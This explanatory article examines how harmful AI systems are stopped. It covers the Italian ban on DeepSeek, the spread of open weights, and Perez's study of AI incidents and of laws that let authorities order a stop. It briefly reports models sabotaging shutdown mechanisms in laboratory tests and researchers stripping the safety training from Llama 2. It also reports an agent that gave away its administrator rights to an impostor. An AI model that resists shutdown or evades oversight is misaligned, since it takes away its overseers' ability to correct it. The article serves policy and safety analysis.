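On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that could rival leading American ones at reasoning. Its free chatbot app became very popular within days. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the app collected and whether DeepSeek stored it in China. The two companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

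The authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets regulators restrict or ban the processing of personal data. It did not have to show that R1 was dangerous. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them about ten weeks later with a revised privacy policy. A block gives a government some influence over a company that wants to return to its market.

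The Italian order applied to the service DeepSeek hosted, not to copies of R1 on other people's computers. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering the model to their cloud customers that same week. A company in Milan could rent R1 from either of them or run it in its own office without sending DeepSeek any data.

This did little to undermine the Garante's purpose, because its objection was to what DeepSeek did with people's data. A model running on a private computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so the open weights gave Italians a way to use R1 without that risk. But if the concern had been that R1 could help somebody attack a hospital, blocking the app would have inconvenienced ordinary users, while a serious attacker could still have run the model on his own computer.

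### What authorities can do once the weights are public

The easiest measure is to remove the weights from popular download sites, but people may already have copied them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights about a week later through a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove all the copies.

The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, is closer to that of the Grok images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the model's training data had included links to child sexual abuse material, and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. The company Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, but other users put copies on the same site. People also publish compressed and retrained versions, which a search for identical files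 would miss.

Governments can also order cloud companies to stop offering a model. This would quickly affect many businesses, because they prefer to rent a model that somebody else maintains. It would not affect customers who rent an empty server and load the weights themselves, or companies in countries that refused to cooperate.

Limits on large computing customers only partly address that gap. R1 has 671 billion weights, each stored in one byte in the published version, so the full model needs about 671 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, so someone can run the full model on a single rented server without being a large customer. Smaller models derived from R1 run on a laptop.

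A limit on large customers would do more against an operation running thousands of agents at once or anyone training a new model from an old one, unless the customer split the work among several accounts. Switches built into chips might eventually close some of these gaps, but they do not exist yet.

The remaining measure is to make the ability less harmful. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. This works no matter who has the model, including criminals and foreign governments. But it is slow, and hospitals often run old software that nobody repairs any more. Some harms, such as intimate images made from a person's photograph without consent, have no technical repair. Britain made it a crime in February 2026 to create such an image of an adult, which may deter people.

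Developers have better options before they publish a model. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leaving certain biology texts out of a model's training made it much harder for others to teach it about biological weapons later. The model could still use such information if a user supplied it. It would also be hard to filter out material on hacking, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

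### How long a stop could keep an ability scarce

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a government stopped a hosted model on the day of its release, people would have to wait roughly four months for an open model of similar ability. If the government stopped it three months after release, the wait would be about one month.

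Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so by this estimate an open equivalent would have followed in early October. The American order lasted eighteen days, about 15% of the time between the two. Such a delay helps mainly if defenders use it to fix their software, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners were already doing with the first Mythos model.

Four months is an average, and a dangerous ability may spread faster or slower than general ability. An open model can catch up on a benchmark its developer trained it to pass and still be worse at carrying out a long attack on a real network. But Anthropic found that several models already available could identify the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so there was no delay for those flaws.

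If rivals learn partly by training on a hosted model's answers, withdrawing the model should also lengthen the lag before they catch up. But another closed model may arrive sooner than an open one, and it might have weaker safeguards. The lag is also measured from a model's public release, and its developer may have had the ability for months before then. An intruder who stole the weights during those months would not have to wait for a rival to catch up.

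### The arguments over open release

Independent research is probably the best argument for publishing weights. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model, measure what happens inside it and repeat each other's experiments, and the developer cannot revoke their access for finding something embarrassing. They can also change the model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

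Open models also keep prices down, because any cloud company can offer them, and they protect customers against a sudden loss of service. Foreign businesses lost access to Fable 5 within hours because of a letter from one government. They would have kept access to an open model. Hugging Face was able to rely on one when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its servers. Open models appeal to people who distrust governments or large AI companies mainly because they have no single point of control.

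That lack of control is also the main objection. The safeguards are easy to remove, and in 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer of a hosted model may notice criminals misusing it and close their accounts, but there are no central records of how people use a model on private computers.

Supporters reply, much as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that the fair test is how much a model adds to existing tools. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took this approach in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. This was reasonable for the models of the time. But applying the test to one release after another can permit a large total increase in danger, since each new model looks only slightly more dangerous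 than the last.

The decision to publish a model's weights should depend on how new its abilities are. If equally capable models are already common, keeping the weights secret greatly hinders research but hardly hinders an attacker. If the model is the first that can break into well-defended networks, delaying publication by several months gives defenders time to prepare, and researchers can study the model under supervision in the meantime.

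Open-weight models currently lag behind hosted ones, which provides some delay, though nobody planned it. Hosted models usually acquire a dangerous ability first, so their developers can watch how people use it and cut off access while others prepare for an open version. If an open-weight model acquired the ability first, there would be no such trial period, and the first sign of trouble might be an attack from a copy that nobody could trace.

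## How often harmful AI systems have been stopped

Fable 5, the Hugging Face breach and Grok became well known partly because somebody tried to stop a system, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when AI does harm. Perez examined about 1,400 records from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a non-profit compiles mainly from news reports. In about 80% of the incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. He also compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and proposed ways to fill the gaps he found.

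### Four questions about a stop

Perez asks the same four questions about any stop, and the answers get harder as the technology becomes more complicated.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, but only in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause a leak or explosion | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Parts of the system, while work already sent elsewhere continues |
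| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Developer, business customer and server operator, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A visible danger | Limits set in advance | Rules for each role | Mostly the company's own judgment, using records the agent might alter |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's | No settled answer; developer, customer and user each know part |

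In the Fable 5 dispute, only the first question was easy, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about the other three.

Even when all four questions have clear answers, people may not stop a dangerous system. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

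### How the study classified incidents

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents in the database as of May 2026. He used 80 to develop his questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been possible. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

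The models agreed on 91% of incidents about whether AI was central, on 80% about what had stopped the system, and on only 60% about whether a stop had been possible. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the judgments about whether a stop was possible score 0.32, which is low. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the judgments on five.

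He settled the disagreements case by case or with fixed rules. If neither gave an answer, he chose the answer less favourable to his argument. He had written the questions before the models classified any of the 1,400 incidents, but he registered his hypotheses and his rules for disagreements only after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents. This still prevented him from adjusting the rules to suit the final totals, though registering everything before the models started would have been a stronger safeguard.

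### Who stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- the company responsible, which withdrew or suspended its own system (76);
- a government agency or other executive authority (58);
- a court (41);
- a platform, cloud company or other infrastructure provider (34);
- an automatic cutoff inside the system (32).

Companies stopped their own systems more often than any other party, but in only about 6% of incidents. Agencies and courts together account for 99 stops, or about 8%. For example, California suspended the self-driving company Pony.ai's permit for driverless tests in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Automatic cutoffs, which are closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch, were the least common type of stop.

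The total depends on what counts as a stop. Perez excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete, so he records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after an accident to prevent another, so it is hard to see why only one counts. Including every prompt withdrawal would raise the share of incidents with a stop above 20%.

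His other checks instead raise the share of incidents without a stop above 80%. It is about 86% when the contested incidents are resolved in favour of his argument, and about 83% among the 677 incidents that the two models classified identically. It is therefore safer to say that most incidents had no stop than to give an exact percentage.

### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, somebody could have. In the other 632, either the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use, which Perez calls a legal gap, or somebody would first have had to build the means, which he calls a technical gap.

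The gap was legal in 506 of those incidents and technical in 126, but the balance varied greatly with the kind of harm and system:

| Kind of harm or system | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
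| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, account for much of the legal share. A website can easily delete a fake video, but the victim often lacks a law that requires it to do so and a remedy that works if the website or the video's creator is abroad. The same applies when a fraudster uses a fake video of a celebrity to sell a worthless investment.

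Biased scoring is also technically easy to stop, because an official can ignore the score. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and kept using it after journalists documented racial bias in its scores. Perez classifies this as a legal gap because no institution had been set up to review or withdraw the program. But Wisconsin's supreme court considered a challenge in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with warnings, which suggests that an authority existed but declined to act.

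A car crash, by contrast, happens too fast for anyone to use legal authority. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot killed its driver when it drove under a white lorry trailer that the car's cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Only a system that detected the trailer could have stopped the car in time, and Tesla had not built one. Vehicles and robots account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps among agents. Chatbots are the largest group among the technical gaps that involved physical harm, mostly because of self-harm or bad medical advice. A chatbot can end a conversation, but it must first detect that the user is in danger.

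The finding that most gaps are legal depends heavily on one rule. Perez told both models to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content before publication. When he reclassified the 78 incidents in which he had used this rule to settle a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to as low as 68%. But the rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal gaps, and if all 249 were counted as technical, the legal share would be 41%. The choice depends on whether stopping a deepfake means preventing its publication or taking it down, which the law can do much more about.

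### Why agents were stopped more often

Systems that acted more independently were stopped more often. A stop occurred in 18% of incidents involving systems that were not agents, 23% of those involving systems that assisted a human decision, and 32% of those involving agents. The difference remained after Perez accounted for the type of harm, although the models were less reliable at classifying a system's independence than at identifying what had stopped it.

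He does not know whether institutions are warier of independent machines or whether those machines are more dangerous. They may also have been stopped more often because the category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and two-thirds of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. A crash is public, and a self-driving car often needs a permit that a regulator can suspend. A software agent working inside a company's network needs no permit and may cause no visible damage, so these figures do not show that officials would stop it more often.

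Of the 120 incidents involving agents in his data, 82 had no stop. The legal and technical gaps in the table account for 35 of these. In the other 47, somebody had a way to stop the agent but did not use it. This was the most common failure for agents, although he does not emphasise it. The same failure occurred at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff could have ended the test but let it continue.

### What incident records leave out

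A database built from news reports will miss many successful stops. If a bank switches off a faulty assistant before it harms anyone, journalists are unlikely to hear about it. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but nobody knows how many it contains. The share of harmful or nearly harmful systems that people stop could therefore be much higher than 20%.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used the same database to examine whether developers and the organisations using their systems respond after a failure. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a recorded response, meaning at least a public acknowledgement. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even when a large technology company had both built and run the system and was known to be responsible. Deepfakes by unknown makers led to the strongest demands for new laws, which fits Perez's view that the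 law is often what is missing. But both studies draw on the same news reports, so they do not independently confirm each other. Richards and colleagues also cite critics who say such reports lack the technical detail needed to learn why a system failed. This makes it hard to judge from them whether a technical stop was possible.

Using a different database would introduce other errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news articles into incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so it can count the same incident again when coverage appears months later. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as a key limitation of work based on public reports, though it describes them as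 a reasonable source on real harms. Neither paper discusses how often anyone stops a harmful system, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 80% figure.

The records are an even weaker guide to catastrophes. Most describe false information, fraud or unfair decisions, and the child hurt at the shopping mall had a scrape and minor bruises. The data also ends in May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Perez found only two systems that seemed to resist being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was Grok, which in 2025 kept raising an unrelated political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither case shows that a machine planned to avoid shutdown.

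Models have resisted shutdown more clearly in laboratory tests. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. In a benchmark with more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Models can therefore resist shutdown, but these tests don't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

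### Forty instruments and seven binding requirements

Perez then looked at whether laws and other rules written for AI provide for stopping a system. Seven of the forty he compared have binding provisions that let an authority order a stop, require a company to carry one out, or require a system to have a built-in means of stopping it. These are the EU's AI Act, China's rules of 2023 and 2026, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act.

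The simplest emergency power is in one of the Korean laws, which lets the head of any central government agency require a company to shut down an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But no particular agency is responsible for using the power, and the government can only recommend that companies build the ability to shut their services down. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also order a suspension or recall.

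California's law is a much weaker example because it can end a customer's use of an AI system over a missing label, but not over harm such as an attack on a hospital. A provider must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made.

The count slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and about ten are voluntary standards, principles or company policies, which could not contain a legally binding requirement. Perez also leaves out laws on other subjects, such as vehicle codes and the export law behind the Fable 5 order.

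His criticism of the seven is more persuasive than the count. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may return. Many also rely on the company to recognise the danger. The AI Act, for example, requires organisations such as hospitals to suspend a risky system, but this depends on monitoring that follows the supplier's instructions.

The instruments also tend to treat an AI system as one object. An agent consists of a model, which produces requests, and an ordinary program, which carries them out. Perez identifies six places to interrupt it: the model, the program's connections to other services, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. If an agent does not stop making payments when told to, the bank can still block them by cancelling its password. None of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent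 at several of these places at once.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Perez would require every company that controls one of these places to maintain a way to stop the agent there, and to agree on a joint plan before the agent is deployed. Having more places to stop an agent also gives impostors more chances to order a stop. In one documented case, an agent deleted its own files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a mechanism outside the agent's control to check and carry out each command.

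To improve the evidence, organisations that use high-risk AI would report serious incidents to the regulator and the supplier at the same time, not to the supplier first. The regulator would have to investigate credible reports and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings.

He also proposes an emergency power that would let officials order cloud companies, the services that carry an agent's requests, and model hosts to interrupt a particular activity if it threatened serious, imminent harm. Each order would set the conditions for resuming the activity and would expire after a short period unless officials renewed it.

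His own data suggests an objection to this power: only 5 of the 35 gaps among agents were legal, so new legal authority would have helped in few of those incidents. The best reply is that most of the technical gaps involved vehicles and robots, whose accidents are over in seconds, whereas software agents can keep working for days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted long enough for officials to issue an order, but they would not have known whom to send it to. The power would be useful against a continuing danger from a known source, but in a case like Hugging Face, the proposals on evidence would first have to help officials identify the source.

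Perez expects some stops to fail, so he also proposes protections that do not depend on finding the agent's operator. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would need a manual stop that anyone could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI. This would also make it safer for a regulator to order a stop on incomplete evidence. People could keep copies of their essential medical and financial records where no agent could reach them.

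The law could also require a delay before actions that are hard to reverse. A bank might hold a large transfer for an hour, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a week. This would work well against an authorised agent that makes a mistake, because the bank enforces the delay whatever the agent does. It would do little against an agent that has broken into a network and copied private data, since the agent can release the copy without anyone's approval.
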